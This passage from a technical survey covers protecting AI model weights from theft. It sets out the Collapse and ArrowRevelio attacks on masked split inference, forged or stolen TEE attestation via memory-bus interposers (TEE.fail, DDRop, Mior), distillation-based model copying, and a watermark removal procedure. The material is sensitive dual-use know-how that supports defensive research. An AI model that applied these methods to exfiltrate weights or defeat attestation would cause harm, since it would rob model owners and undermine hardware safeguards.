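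Many schemes change their secrets regularly, which is normally good practice in cryptography. Here it can help the thief. Suppose that only the mask changes between two versions of the same layer. If the thief subtracts one from the other,

$$(W+L_1)-(W+L_2)=L_1-L_2,$$

the weights cancel and only the masks are left. When the scaling and shuffling change as well, Collapse has to line up the columns first. It takes, say, 32 columns from each of two versions and counts how many independent directions the 64 columns span together. With rank-two masks, the count is 36 if both sets come from the same 32 original columns, and it goes up by one for each column that doesn't match. By swapping columns and counting again, the thief can match the two versions completely. Four matched versions are enough to remove the mask. The thief then compares the result with the public checkpoint to recover the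 original order and find the changed weights, and trains it briefly on no more than 1% of the original training data.

The tests covered four models with up to 1.5 billion weights, in ten combinations of model and task, with one run for each. They included the *baseline without the stolen file*, here the public checkpoint fine-tuned on the same 1% of the data:

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unprotected stolen model | 91.1% |
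| Collapse against ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| Collapse against all four disguises together | 90.0% |
| Public checkpoint, no stolen file | 62.5% |
| Disguised weights without recovery | About 40% |

ArrowCloak destroyed less than 3% of the theft's value and the full combination destroyed about 4%, by the formula given earlier.

### More expensive disguises

An owner could keep ArrowCloak's design but use a mask of higher rank. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT with a two-answer sentiment task, where a useless copy would agree with the original about half the time. They also compared the amount of arithmetic the TEE would need to remove the mask with the amount it would need to do all the protected multiplications itself.

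| Rank of the mask | Rebuilt model agrees with the original | TEE's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

The attack still found the order of the columns almost perfectly at every rank, but it could not recover the part of the weights hidden under the mask, like the third number in column c of the example. The rebuilt model became useless only at rank 512, when the TEE had to do as much arithmetic as if it had run the layers alone.

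The designers of Collapse proposed a disguise that mixes columns instead. Each released column is a blend of two private ones, and the rows are mixed as well:

$$\widetilde X=XM_X,\qquad \widetilde W=M_X^{-1}(W+S+L)M_W.$$

$M_X$ and $M_W$ are mostly zeros, so the TEE can apply and undo them with little computation. A BERT block took 903 milliseconds, slightly less than under ArrowCloak. Collapse now averaged 62.2%, about the same as the baseline. But the smaller of two Qwen models reached 66.9% on the sentiment task, against a baseline of 51.2%.

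This is weak evidence of security, because Collapse looks for unmixed columns and the tests didn't adapt it to the new scheme. ArrowCloak had also defeated the attack it was designed against. The new scheme's designers don't claim that it is secure in general, and they leave attacks tailored to $M_X$ and $M_W$ for later work. They also discuss an older scheme, GroupCover, which mixes columns in groups but chooses the groups by how similar the columns are, so a public checkpoint may help a thief guess the groups.

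MOSAIC, which Chiang, Zingg, Kostiainen and Capkun released at the end of July 2026, is a more demanding scheme whose security is based on LWE and the related problem of learning parity with noise (LPN). Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, describe it as hiding both the inputs and the model from the graphics processors that do most of the computation. It adds some noise to the results and doesn't check whether the processors have calculated correctly. On the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5, it used three untrusted graphics processors. Its trusted side, a powerful graphics processor with a very fast link to the others, spent 43 milliseconds on each token. The system therefore suits a data centre with some protected graphics processors, but wouldn't fit on a phone.

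*Maverick* generated tokens 10 to 12 times faster than MOSAIC on the same model, not counting the time to prepare its masks, and it checks the results. But it hides only the user's inputs and assumes that the weights are public. Its way of making masks is still relevant to the precomputed-noise attack. It combines a few vectors picked at random from a very large collection, rather than the same ten every time, and under the LPN assumption nobody can efficiently tell such masks from truly random ones. The table of precomputed products for these vectors is at least as large as the weight matrix. *Maverick*'s table can be public because its weights are. An owner with secret weights would have to hide the table, because anyone who had it could work out the weights, but it would not fit in a small TEE.

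### Models with no public relative

Only one of the four attacks works without a public checkpoint:

| Attack | Needs a public checkpoint | What else the thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| ArrowMatch (2025) | Yes | Answers from the protected model |
| Precomputed noise (February 2026) | No | Ability to send false data to the TEE |
| ArrowRevelio (August 2026) | Yes | Nothing |
| Collapse (September 2026) | Yes | Several versions of the disguised weights and a little training data |

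The attacker also needs the checkpoint that the protected model was fine-tuned from. Liu and colleagues tried ArrowRevelio on a fine-tuned GPT-2 using a different GPT-2, trained separately from scratch. Only 0.09% of the columns matched correctly, and the rebuilt model scored 51.83% on a task where guessing gives about 50%. A company that trains a model from scratch and never releases any version of it is therefore much safer from these three attacks than one that fine-tunes an open model.

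That safety depends more on the model's history than on the disguise. It ends if the company publishes an earlier checkpoint of the same model, or if one leaks. A thief who doesn't know which public model was the starting point can test candidates by checking how clearly their columns match. The true starting point scored 0.80 on this test, while the unrelated GPT-2 scored 0.009.

Some steps of the attacks also work without a public model. ArrowRevelio finds the direction of the mask from the released weights alone, and Collapse removes low-rank masks by comparing versions. A model trained from scratch is therefore protected mainly by the shuffling and scaling, which nobody has yet shown how to undo from its released weights alone. But in a system like TransLinkGuard with precomputed noise, the TEE's replies reveal the shuffled order, so the thief doesn't have to work it out from the weights.

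## Tying a model to approved machines

Split inference exists because many TEEs are too small or too slow to run a whole model. TEEs in recent server processors can run one, which allows a simpler approach. The owner distributes the model as an encrypted file and sends the decryption key to a machine only after a check confirms what the machine is and what software it is running. NVIDIA, whose processors run many of the largest models, considers weight theft by the machines' owners the biggest risk for companies that supply models. Its software for protected containers keeps a model encrypted until the machine passes this check.

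### From challenge to key

Say that a hospital wants to run a company's language model in its own server room. The hospital holds the encrypted file, and the company runs a *key broker*, a program that holds the decryption key $K$. When the hospital's server starts, five things happen:

1. The server asks the broker for a challenge $c$, a random number that the broker will accept only once.
2. The processor computes a measurement $m$, a fingerprint of the software in its protected area. Changing one byte of the software changes the fingerprint.
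3. The protected software creates a new pair of transport keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key $t$, but only the matching private key, which stays in the protected area, can decrypt it.
4. The processor signs a report containing $c$, $m$ and $t$. If the model runs on a graphics processor, that chip signs a report too.
5. The broker checks the signatures, the challenge and the measurement. If everything matches, it encrypts $K$ with $t$ and sends the result.

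The challenge stops a thief from reusing an old report, and the measurement stops the hospital from loading a program that writes the weights to disk. Including $t$ in the report is meant to stop a thief from passing on another machine's report and receiving the key in that machine's place.

The broker also needs to know that the signature came from a real chip. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how this works on NVIDIA's Hopper processors. The chip creates an attestation key each time it starts and uses it to sign the report. A second key, built into the chip, signs the attestation key, and a chain of certificates links that built-in key to NVIDIA. With the newer Blackwell processors, the broker or another verifier checks reports from both the main processor and the graphics processor. The graphics processor releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after these checks succeed, according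 to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

Tying the report to the right connection is difficult. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, 2026) describes a study of attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with the encryption used on the web. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding a report to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection. The user's computer checked a genuine server but then encrypted its data for a malicious one. The flaw affected working systems, including one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

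### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells protected computing, released an open standard for this exchange, the *Weight Custody Manifest* (WCM). OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026). The manifest is a small file that identifies one set of weights and lists the software measurements allowed to unlock it and the kinds of hardware evidence required. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign the manifest.

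The broker has to know in advance which manifest to trust. Otherwise a thief could write a manifest that approves their own software and sign it with their own keys, and all its signatures would be valid.

OPAQUE published an example that anyone can run. It makes two requests to the same broker, one with an approved measurement and one with a measurement that stands for altered software. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for the first request and refused the second because its measurement was not on the list. But the broker and the "protected" software are parts of one ordinary Python program, the attestation reports are made up, the key is a placeholder, and there are no weights. The example shows that the program compares measurements correctly, which is the easiest part of protecting a model this way.

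The standard also comes with 91 tests, which cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, what the software does with the key afterwards, and the ancestry of models derived from other models. The reference software passed all 91. The tests have the same limits as the example because the certificates behind the processor reports are artificial. They also leave out the cryptographic check of reports from graphics processors, which do most of the computation in a large model. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). These runs are better evidence that uncompromised machines can get their keys, but they don't show what happens when someone attacks a machine.

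Checking the measurement confirms only that the machine is running approved software, which may still be unsafe. If the builder approves a program with a function for exporting the weights, the broker will give that program the key. Someone therefore has to read the approved software and look for ways the weights could leave the machine, including through debugging and backup features that engineers often leave in.

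A more serious limit comes from the signature itself. The broker evaluates

$$\mathrm{Verify}(pk,\ \text{report},\ \text{signature}),$$

where $pk$ is the chip's public key. The answer depends only on these three inputs. If somebody extracts the chip's private key and signs a report on a laptop, the result is just as valid as a signature made inside the chip, and no closer inspection can tell them apart. The broker can refuse keys that it knows to be stolen, but first someone has to discover the theft.

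Each chip has its own key, so stealing one key exposes only that chip's identity. But a thief can use that identity to make any number of fake machines appear genuine, which Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, calls "Break Once, Run Everywhere". A thief needs only one fake machine to steal a model, because every customer's server decrypts the same weights.

### The cost of protecting a whole model

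On servers, running a language model entirely inside a TEE now slows it only modestly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. On Intel processors, protection reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 10% and increased the delay by less than 20%. On NVIDIA's H100, it reduced throughput by 4 to 8%. An owner who loses 8% of throughput needs about 9% more machines to serve the same number of users.

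Most of the slowdown on the H100 comes from moving data and commands between the main processor and the graphics processor, because the two must encrypt everything they exchange. The multiplications run at nearly full speed, so the percentage slowdown is smaller when each exchange sets off more computation, as happens with longer inputs, larger batches of requests and larger models. For example, 1 millisecond of encryption slows a 20-millisecond step by 5% but a 200-millisecond step by only 0.5%. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion.

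This is harder on phones because they have much less memory. A language model that permanently occupied gigabytes of protected memory would leave too little for other apps. But if the phone frees the memory after each use, it has to load and decrypt the model again before it can answer. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a system for the TEE in Arm processors, loads and decrypts later layers while the phone computes the earlier ones. It can do this because a language model always uses its layers in the same order. The system also lets protected and ordinary programs take turns on the phone's AI processor.

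Compared with a basic TEE version that has neither improvement, *TZ-LLM* cut the wait for the first token by up to 90.9% and produced later tokens up to 23.2% faster in tests on a device with a Rockchip processor. Good engineering can therefore make a protected model much faster, but measuring how much protection slows a model requires a comparison with an unprotected one.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that manufacturers have moved toward TEEs that are fast but give up resistance to physical attacks. Intel's earlier design for personal computers encrypted up to 512 megabytes of memory and could detect tampering. To cover a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to a simpler form of encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

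### Attacks with a cheap circuit board

Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, researchers published several attacks on these server TEEs. Most use an *interposer*, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Access needed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Reading and changing memory protected by Intel SGX | Limited access to the motherboard | Under €50 |
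| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD-protected machine | Physical access and control of the server's software | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | A victim's memory on Intel TDX, and forged measurements | One short visit and control of the server's software | $159 in parts |
| Mior (2026) | Memory protected by AMD SEV-SNP, and forged attestation reports | Control of the server's software only | None |

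(SGX and TDX are Intel's TEEs, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.)

KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, announced it as an attack on the strongest defences on the market. Battering RAM and WireTap, a related attack from the same period, both worked on an older type of memory, DDR4. In late October 2025, Keysight noted that neither team could test TDX, which runs on the newer DDR5. Less than a week later, the WireTap team released TEE.fail, which works on DDR5.

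For a model's owner, the most damaging result in *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) was the theft of attestation keys. The researchers took the keys from fully updated Intel machines with the best possible security status, and could then sign any report they liked. They also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and ran programs on a graphics processor without any protection while still passing the checks. WCM's 91 tests leave out the cryptographic check of graphics processor reports. Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of equipment at around $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

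In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) got a genuine Intel processor to sign a false measurement with its real key, so they didn't need to steal the key. They started their own virtual machine on the processor and replaced the machine's measurement with that of a trusted one. A broker that received a report with this measurement would find a valid signature, a fresh challenge and an approved measurement, and would encrypt the model's key for the thief. Intel offers a stricter memory setting than the default, which prevents attackers from reading a victim's memory in this way but doesn't stop them from forging the measurement of their own machine.

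*Mior* (2026) needs no physical access. Whoever controls the hypervisor, the program that runs a server's virtual machines, can use the attack to read protected memory or forge reports on AMD hardware. Cloud companies and customers who host the model both control the hypervisor.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that physical attacks such as those using interposers are out of scope, meaning that Intel never promised its product would stop them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the same and added that AMD planned no fix. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that both companies had responded to Battering RAM in much the same way. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update to existing processors can't change how they encrypt memory.

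This is a reasonable position for a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre and wants to protect its customers from each other. It is much less reassuring for a standard like WCM, which, in Siddique's words to Pogorelec, "protects the model from the customer". A customer who keeps the server in its own building has unlimited physical access to it. The owner's risk also grows with every customer. If each of 200 customers has a 1% chance per year of extracting the weights, or of employing someone who does, the chance of at least one leak is

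$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%.$$

Chuang and colleagues suggest that brokers check where a machine is, or accept only particular processors known to be in secure places. A thief would then have to attack one of those processors instead of buying their own. This suits a developer that rents machines from a large cloud company, but it would rule out the hospital's server room. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that guarded data centres have technicians, contractors and suppliers, and that a government can order a company to grant it access.

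Graphics processors may be harder to attack this way, because their main memory sits in the same package as the processor and has no slot for an interposer. Sources describe this memory as unencrypted on Hopper chips but disagree about Blackwell. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights as unencrypted on both, protected only by access rules, because decrypting them at every step would take too long. *Confidential LLM Inference* lists memory encryption among Blackwell's improvements. None of the attacks in the table read the weights from a graphics processor. A thief with a forged report doesn't need to, because the broker releases the key.

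### Keys that come from the chip itself

A broker has to be reachable whenever a machine starts. The owner can avoid this with a *device-bound licence*, which is the model's key encrypted for one particular chip and sent along with the model. All customers get the same encrypted file, plus a short licence that only their own chip can open. This requires each chip to have its own secret that nobody can read out.

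Some chips get this secret from tiny manufacturing differences between their transistors. When a common type of memory cell receives power, it settles at 0 or 1, and these differences make most cells more likely to settle at one value than the other. The pattern across thousands of cells is different in every chip but roughly the same each time a chip is switched on. Engineers call such a circuit a *physically unclonable function* (PUF). The secret is readable only while the chip has power, so a thief can't find it by examining a chip that is switched off.

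A decryption key must be exactly the same each time, because one wrong bit makes decryption fail. The chip therefore stores public helper data to correct for cells that start up differently. Suppose that five cells start up as 01101 and that the key bit is 1. The chip repeats the key bit five times, giving 11111, XORs this with the start-up pattern, and stores the result, 10010. At the next start, one cell flips and the pattern is 01001. XORing this with the stored 10010 gives 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so the chip recovers the correct key bit.

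More cells per bit make the key more reliable. If each cell has a 10% chance of flipping, a 128-bit key would fail as follows:

| Cells per key bit | Cells needed | Starts at which the key fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | 67% |
| 15 | 1,920 | 0.4% |
| 25 | 3,200 | About 1 in 50,000 |

Real designs use more efficient codes than simple repetition, but heat and age still change the cells. If a chip's pattern drifts too far for the code to correct, the legitimate owner permanently loses access to the model.

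A PUF protects the key but not the model, because the chip still has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, as in any other TEE.

### Building the lock into the arithmetic

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, avoid decrypting the weights at all. In their *hardware-protected neural network*, the chip holds a secret key and uses it to change the calculation. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, and the chip then reverses the sign of the sum if the neuron's key bit $k_j$ is 1:

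$$\text{output}_j=f\Big((-1)^{k_j}\sum_i w_{ij}x_i\Big).$$

The owner trains the network with these reversals in place and can then publish the weights. On an ordinary chip, many signs are wrong. If a neuron's sum is 3 and its key bit is 1, the right chip passes −3 to the activation function. With ReLU, the output is then 0, whereas an ordinary chip passes 3 and gets 3. In tests on several networks and image collections, accuracy fell by 73 to 80 percentage points without the right chip.

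This is cheap to build, since reversing a sign takes very little circuitry. But the lock hides less than it seems to. Where each neuron has its own weights, reversing its sum is the same as reversing the sign of every weight that feeds it. Let $s=(-1)^{k_j}$, let $\eta$ be the size of a training step, and let $g$ be the gradient that an ordinary network with weights $sw$ would have. Training on the protected chip changes $w$ to $w-\eta s g$. Multiplying by $s$, and using $s^2=1$, gives

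$$sw\ \rightarrow\ sw-\eta g,$$

which is a normal training step for the ordinary network. The published file is therefore an ordinary trained network in which some neurons have their signs reversed. All the sizes of the weights are correct, and the thief is missing one bit per neuron.

Chakraborty and colleagues found that the lock withstood fine-tuning. A thief could have more success by training one multiplier per neuron and leaving the weights unchanged. Chen and colleagues defeated passport layers this way, and there too the signs of the scales carried most of the secret. Even plain fine-tuning can greatly weaken a lock, as it did with the earlier hardware lock that Alam and Mukhopadhyay cite. The network also has to match the key in the chip. If many chips share one key, extracting it from one chip unlocks the model everywhere, because anyone who knows the key can imitate the chip in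 software.

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) has the more modest aim of making a stolen model inconvenient to run on the wrong machine, without a secret key in the chip. One of its methods ties the model to measurable features of the hardware, such as how many clock cycles an arithmetic operation takes. A thief who can edit the program may be able to supply the expected numbers instead of measuring them.

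Their other approach makes the model inefficient on other machines, for example by training it to break when someone *quantizes* it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. A 14-gigabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight shrinks to 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. If only the larger version works, the thief needs a more expensive graphics card. That could discourage a hobbyist, but it would hardly affect a company that already owns large servers. Owners still lose little by trying these locks, because they add very little work or delay for authorized users.

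### Switching off the chip instead of the model

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a lock on the processor. Its main purpose is to prevent dangerous uses of AI, and protecting models is at most a side effect. The chip works only while it has a valid licence. To renew the licence, the chip generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs it. The chip then checks the signature with a public key built into the circuit. Since the number is new each time, an old licence can't be reused.

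A single check of this kind would be an obvious target for anyone with the equipment to alter a chip. Petrie therefore puts thousands of independent *security blocks* in each chip, spread among the circuits that do the computing. Suppose that an attacker can disable any one block with a 99.9% chance of success, and that the chip needs all its blocks to be either satisfied or disabled. With one block the attack nearly always works. With 5,000 it works with a chance of

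$$0.999^{5000}\approx 0.7\%.$$

This assumes that the attempts succeed or fail independently. But the blocks all share a design, so a mistake in it would let an attacker disable them all in the same way, as would theft of the authority's signing key. Petrie's blocks use standard circuit parts, so existing factories could make them, but they have to be built into a processor when it is made and can't be added to the ones already in data centres.

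When the licence for a chip with an off-switch lapses, the chip stops running every model, including those that have nothing to do with the theft. But a thief who copies an unencrypted model to a chip without security blocks can keep using it. With key release, withholding the key leaves the chip working and makes only that one model unavailable, on any hardware, as long as nobody has saved a decrypted copy. An owner could combine the two by releasing the key only to chips with an off-switch. The licensing authority could then stop a machine that has already decrypted the model, which the key broker can't do if the machine's software doesn't carry out its commands.

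### When the owner stops renewing

Under WCM, permission to use a model can expire. The protected software has to renew it at set intervals, and if it fails to do so, it must stop answering and wipe the key from memory. Whether this disables a copy depends on where the copy is and in what form:

| Copy | After the owner stops renewing |
|---|---|
| Running in a TEE | Works until the current permission runs out, then stops |
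| Encrypted file on a disk | Can't start again, because the broker refuses the key |
| Decrypted weights that someone saved earlier | Work indefinitely on any suitable machine |
| Offline, with a licence that expires | Works until the expiry date, if the chip has a clock it can trust |
| Offline, with a permanent licence for one chip | Works as long as the chip does |
| On a chip with an off-switch | Stops when the chip's licence lapses, but the file may work elsewhere |

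Revocation does not disable a saved decrypted copy, which is the copy that matters most in a theft. Stopping renewals is much more useful against a customer who has followed the rules so far, for example when a contract ends or the owner finds a dangerous fault in the model.

Wiping the key is also hard to guarantee. Siddique warns that a change of status in the Python software doesn't prove that the key is gone from memory. Wiping means writing something else over the key, and DDRop makes writes to memory disappear. On a tampered-with server, the software could try to wipe the key and get no error, even though the key was still in memory.

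An offline copy relies on a local clock to enforce its licence's expiry date. If the protected software reads the time from the machine's operating system, the customer can set the clock back and keep using an expired licence. A clock inside the protected hardware prevents this if it keeps running when the power is off. The owner could instead license a fixed number of answers and have the chip count them. The count must then survive restarts, and the customer must not be able to restore an earlier value from a backup.

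Short renewal intervals let the owner stop a copy quickly, but they make honest customers more dependent on the broker. Suppose that many machines renew at evenly spread times, each at the last moment, and that the broker goes down for two hours:

| Renewal interval | Longest a revoked copy keeps running | Machines that stop during the outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | All |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 8% |
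| 30 days | 30 days | 0.3% |

Renewing permission early keeps machines running through short broker outages. If permission lasts 24 hours and each machine starts asking for a new one after 12, no outage shorter than 12 hours stops a running machine, and a revoked copy still runs for at most a day. But a machine that restarts during the outage can't fetch its key, even if its permission hasn't expired. A power cut that hits both the broker and the customers is therefore worse than a failure of the broker alone. Running several brokers in different places reduces this risk, but each one holds the key and gives a thief another target.

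Ordinary maintenance can also lock out an honest customer. A security update changes the software's measurement, and the broker will refuse the new version until the builder and the custodian have signed a manifest that includes it. If they are slow, the hospital must either run software with a known security flaw or go without the model. If they keep old measurements in the manifest to avoid this, a thief can install an old version and exploit its flaw to get the weights.

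When a chip fails, the customer needs a new licence from the owner, because the old one is tied to that chip. A hospital that relies on the model would want a spare machine with its own licence ready. If the owner has gone out of business, nobody can issue a replacement, and the encrypted file is useless even to a customer who paid for permanent use. The software industry usually guards against this with escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the program and releases it if the supplier fails. For a locked model, the third party would have to keep the decryption key.

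## Watermarks that cannot be removed without damaging the model

A *model watermark* lets an owner show that a suspect model is a copy of their own, but it doesn't stop the copy from running. A thief who uses the stolen model in private, where the owner can't test it, has no reason to remove the mark. If the thief sells access to the model, the mark can support a lawsuit or, as a later section describes, a claim on a financial deposit. The most ambitious designs entangle the mark with the model's skill, so that removing it ruins the model and the owner can still identify any working copy they can test.

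### Marks made of trigger inputs

The usual way to mark a classifier is to teach it a few wrong answers that only the owner knows about. For example, the owner takes some pictures of the digit 1, adds a small white square in a corner, labels them "9", and mixes them into the training data. The network learns to read ordinary 1s correctly and stamped 1s as 9s. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it stamped 1s, called *trigger inputs*, and counts how many come back as 9. An unmarked network would rarely make this mistake, so a few dozen tries can settle the matter. The owner needs only the model's answers, not the file. (The "stain" of Sutton and colleagues, from the same work as their lock, writes a trigger of this kind into a finished model by hand.)

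Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020) explain in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* why such marks can be easy to lose. A large network has more capacity than its task needs, and training tends to put the trigger rule in the spare capacity. Jia and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 32 neurons on handwritten digits, and found that stamped digits activated different and fewer neurons than ordinary ones. A thief with the model file can run ordinary images through the network and prune the neurons that rarely respond, which may delete the mark with almost no loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning can have the same effect, because the weights change and the new data contains no examples of the trigger.

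### Copying a model through its answers

Developers often use *distillation*, training a new model on another's outputs, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. A thief can copy someone else's model the same way, by sending it many inputs and training a new model on the answers.

Distillation can also get around the locks in the earlier sections. A customer with a valid key can run the unlocked model on many inputs and train a new, keyless network on its answers. Keeping the weights in a TEE doesn't prevent this, because the answers have to leave the TEE to be useful. A thief with only a locked file can't do it, because a locked model gives bad answers.

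A copy trained on a model's answers is usually worse than the original. In *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a network scored 93.6% on CIFAR-10, and copies trained on 25,000 of its answers scored 87% or 90%, depending on the method. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that distilled language models typically fall well short of the model they copy.

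Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory in September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused these companies and three other Chinese ones of similar campaigns. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) presented early evidence suggesting that new methods had cut the amount of data collected by around 90 to 99%.

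Distillation can remove an ordinary watermark without the thief even trying. Jia and colleagues show this with a tiny network that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if they add up to more than 1. The owner marks it so that it also answers "yes" whenever the second number is −1. The marked network answers "yes" if this score is positive:

$$x_1+2\max(x_2,0)-\max(x_2+2,\,0)+1.$$

For ordinary inputs the score is $x_1+x_2-1$, as it should be. For $x_2=-1$ it is $x_1$, which is positive, so the mark works. A thief who asks only about ordinary inputs ends up with a copy whose score is about

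$$0.96\,x_1+1.08\max(x_2,0)-1.$$

For $x_2=-1$ this is never above −0.04, so the copy outputs "no". The copy does the task almost perfectly but did not learn the mark, because the thief never queried the original model with $x_2=-1$.

### Making the mark share the model's features

Jia and colleagues designed *entangled watermarks* to survive distillation. They train the network to process trigger inputs in nearly the same way as ordinary members of the target class. For example, if the network is trained to classify a 1 with a stamp on it as a 9, the same neurons handle stamped 1s and real 9s. The network's answers to ordinary inputs therefore also carry some information about the watermark.

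They measure the mixing with the *soft nearest neighbour loss* (SNNL). Take $N$ inputs in two groups, stamped 1s and real 9s, and let $x_i$ be the network's internal response to input $i$ at some layer. Then

$$\mathrm{SNNL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\displaystyle\sum_{j\neq i,\ \text{same group}}e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/T}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/T}}.$$

Each exponential is close to 1 for two similar responses and close to 0 for two very different ones. The numerator adds up how close input $i$ is to its own group, and the denominator how close it is to all inputs. The temperature $T$ sets the distance at which two responses stop counting as close, and training adjusts it.

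Suppose each group has two inputs and $T$ is 1. If both stamped 1s produce the response 0 and both real 9s produce 3, every fraction is almost 1, and the SNNL is almost 0. If all four produce the same response, every fraction is 1/3, and the SNNL is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A high value therefore means the groups are thoroughly mixed.

The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}-\kappa\sum_{l}\mathrm{SNNL}_l.$$

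The first term is the ordinary training error. The second sums the SNNL over the layers $l$, and because the owner subtracts it, training increases the mixing. $\kappa$ sets how much the mixing matters compared with accuracy. The owner applies the second term only to occasional batches that contain trigger inputs. Altogether, the network processes 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

Jia and colleagues then simulated a thief who knows the marked network's design, has all its training inputs, and trains a copy from scratch on its answers. The last two columns show how often the copy gave the owner's chosen answer to a trigger input, minus the rate for an unmarked network.

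| Data and type of network | Accuracy lost to entanglement | Ordinary mark in the copy | Entangled mark in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | 0.1 points | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing pictures, small network | 0.2 points | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Spoken words, recurrent network | 0.6 points | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| Clothing pictures, ResNet-18 | 3.3 points | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.4 points | 7.8% | 18.7% |
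| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.3 points | 8.3% | 21.6% |

Even 18.7% is enough for the owner to claim the copy with 95% confidence after just under 100 queries. But the mark is much weaker in the last three rows. A ResNet adds each block's input to its output, and Jia and colleagues found that this made stamped images harder to mix with the target class, so for ResNets they took the trigger inputs from a different dataset. On CIFAR-10, only 25.7% of the triggers worked in the marked network itself, so most of them had already failed before the theft. The results also varied by more than 12 points from run to run, so the difference between 7.8% and 18.7% is weak evidence.

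On the easier datasets, pruning a copy until the mark fell below 20% lowered accuracy by more than 40 points. A thief who fine-tuned the copy after pruning did better, and could delete half the neurons and reduce the mark to about 20% before accuracy suffered. However, this thief fine-tuned on answers from the marked network, and training on those answers partly restores the mark. A thief with even a small set of independently labelled images might have done better.

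The mark also depends on secrecy. A thief who knew everything except which two classes the owner had chosen could guess a pair and train the copy to keep them apart. With ten classes, there are 90 possible pairs. On the clothing pictures, a correct guess reduced the mark from 48.8% to 6.3%, and a wrong one to 22.8%.

### Forty-two points, or half a point

*ClearMark* (Krauß, Stang and Dmitrienko, 2023) provides evidence that removing a watermark damages the model. The method trains a network to run in both directions with the same weights. The network turns a picture into scores for each class when run forwards, and turns a secret list of numbers into a picture of letters, such as "ABCD", when run backwards. The owner trains the backward direction first and then alternates between the two, which spreads the watermark over every layer. To check a suspect model, the owner runs the secret numbers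 backwards through it and looks at the picture. This requires the model file, so it doesn't help against a thief who only sells the model's answers.

In one test, an attacker tried to erase eleven such pictures from a small digit-reading network by training it to produce meaningless ones instead. Accuracy fell from 89.10% to 83.89% after one training step, 70.38% after two, 56.39% after three and 46.52% after four. The letters were still readable after two steps and partly readable after three. They were completely gone only after the fourth, when accuracy had fallen by 42.58 points. This was the most extreme case, and other attempts to erase or overwrite the mark mostly lowered accuracy by between 10 and 19 points.

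All these figures are for the network right after the erasure, before any repair training. The original network took about a minute and a half to train, and 89% is a poor score on these digits, where Jia and colleagues' small network reached 99%. More training on unseen digits raised ClearMark's network to 97% with the mark still in place. A thief who had erased the mark would surely retrain too, so the 42.58 points don't measure how good the final copy would be.

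Xiao and colleagues built a removal attack that includes the repair. Their thief has the marked network and 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, with labels:

1. The thief distorts some of the images strongly, in the direction that most confuses the network, and gives each distorted image a random label.
2. The thief resets the network's last layer.
3. The thief fine-tunes the network on the ordinary and distorted images together, with a penalty that discourages the last layer from returning to its old weights.

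The attack exploits how owners make trigger inputs. A plain 1 and a stamped 1 look almost the same, but the model puts them in different classes, so a class boundary must run between them. The thief doesn't need to find the stamp, because the distorted images change the boundaries on all sides of the ordinary images.

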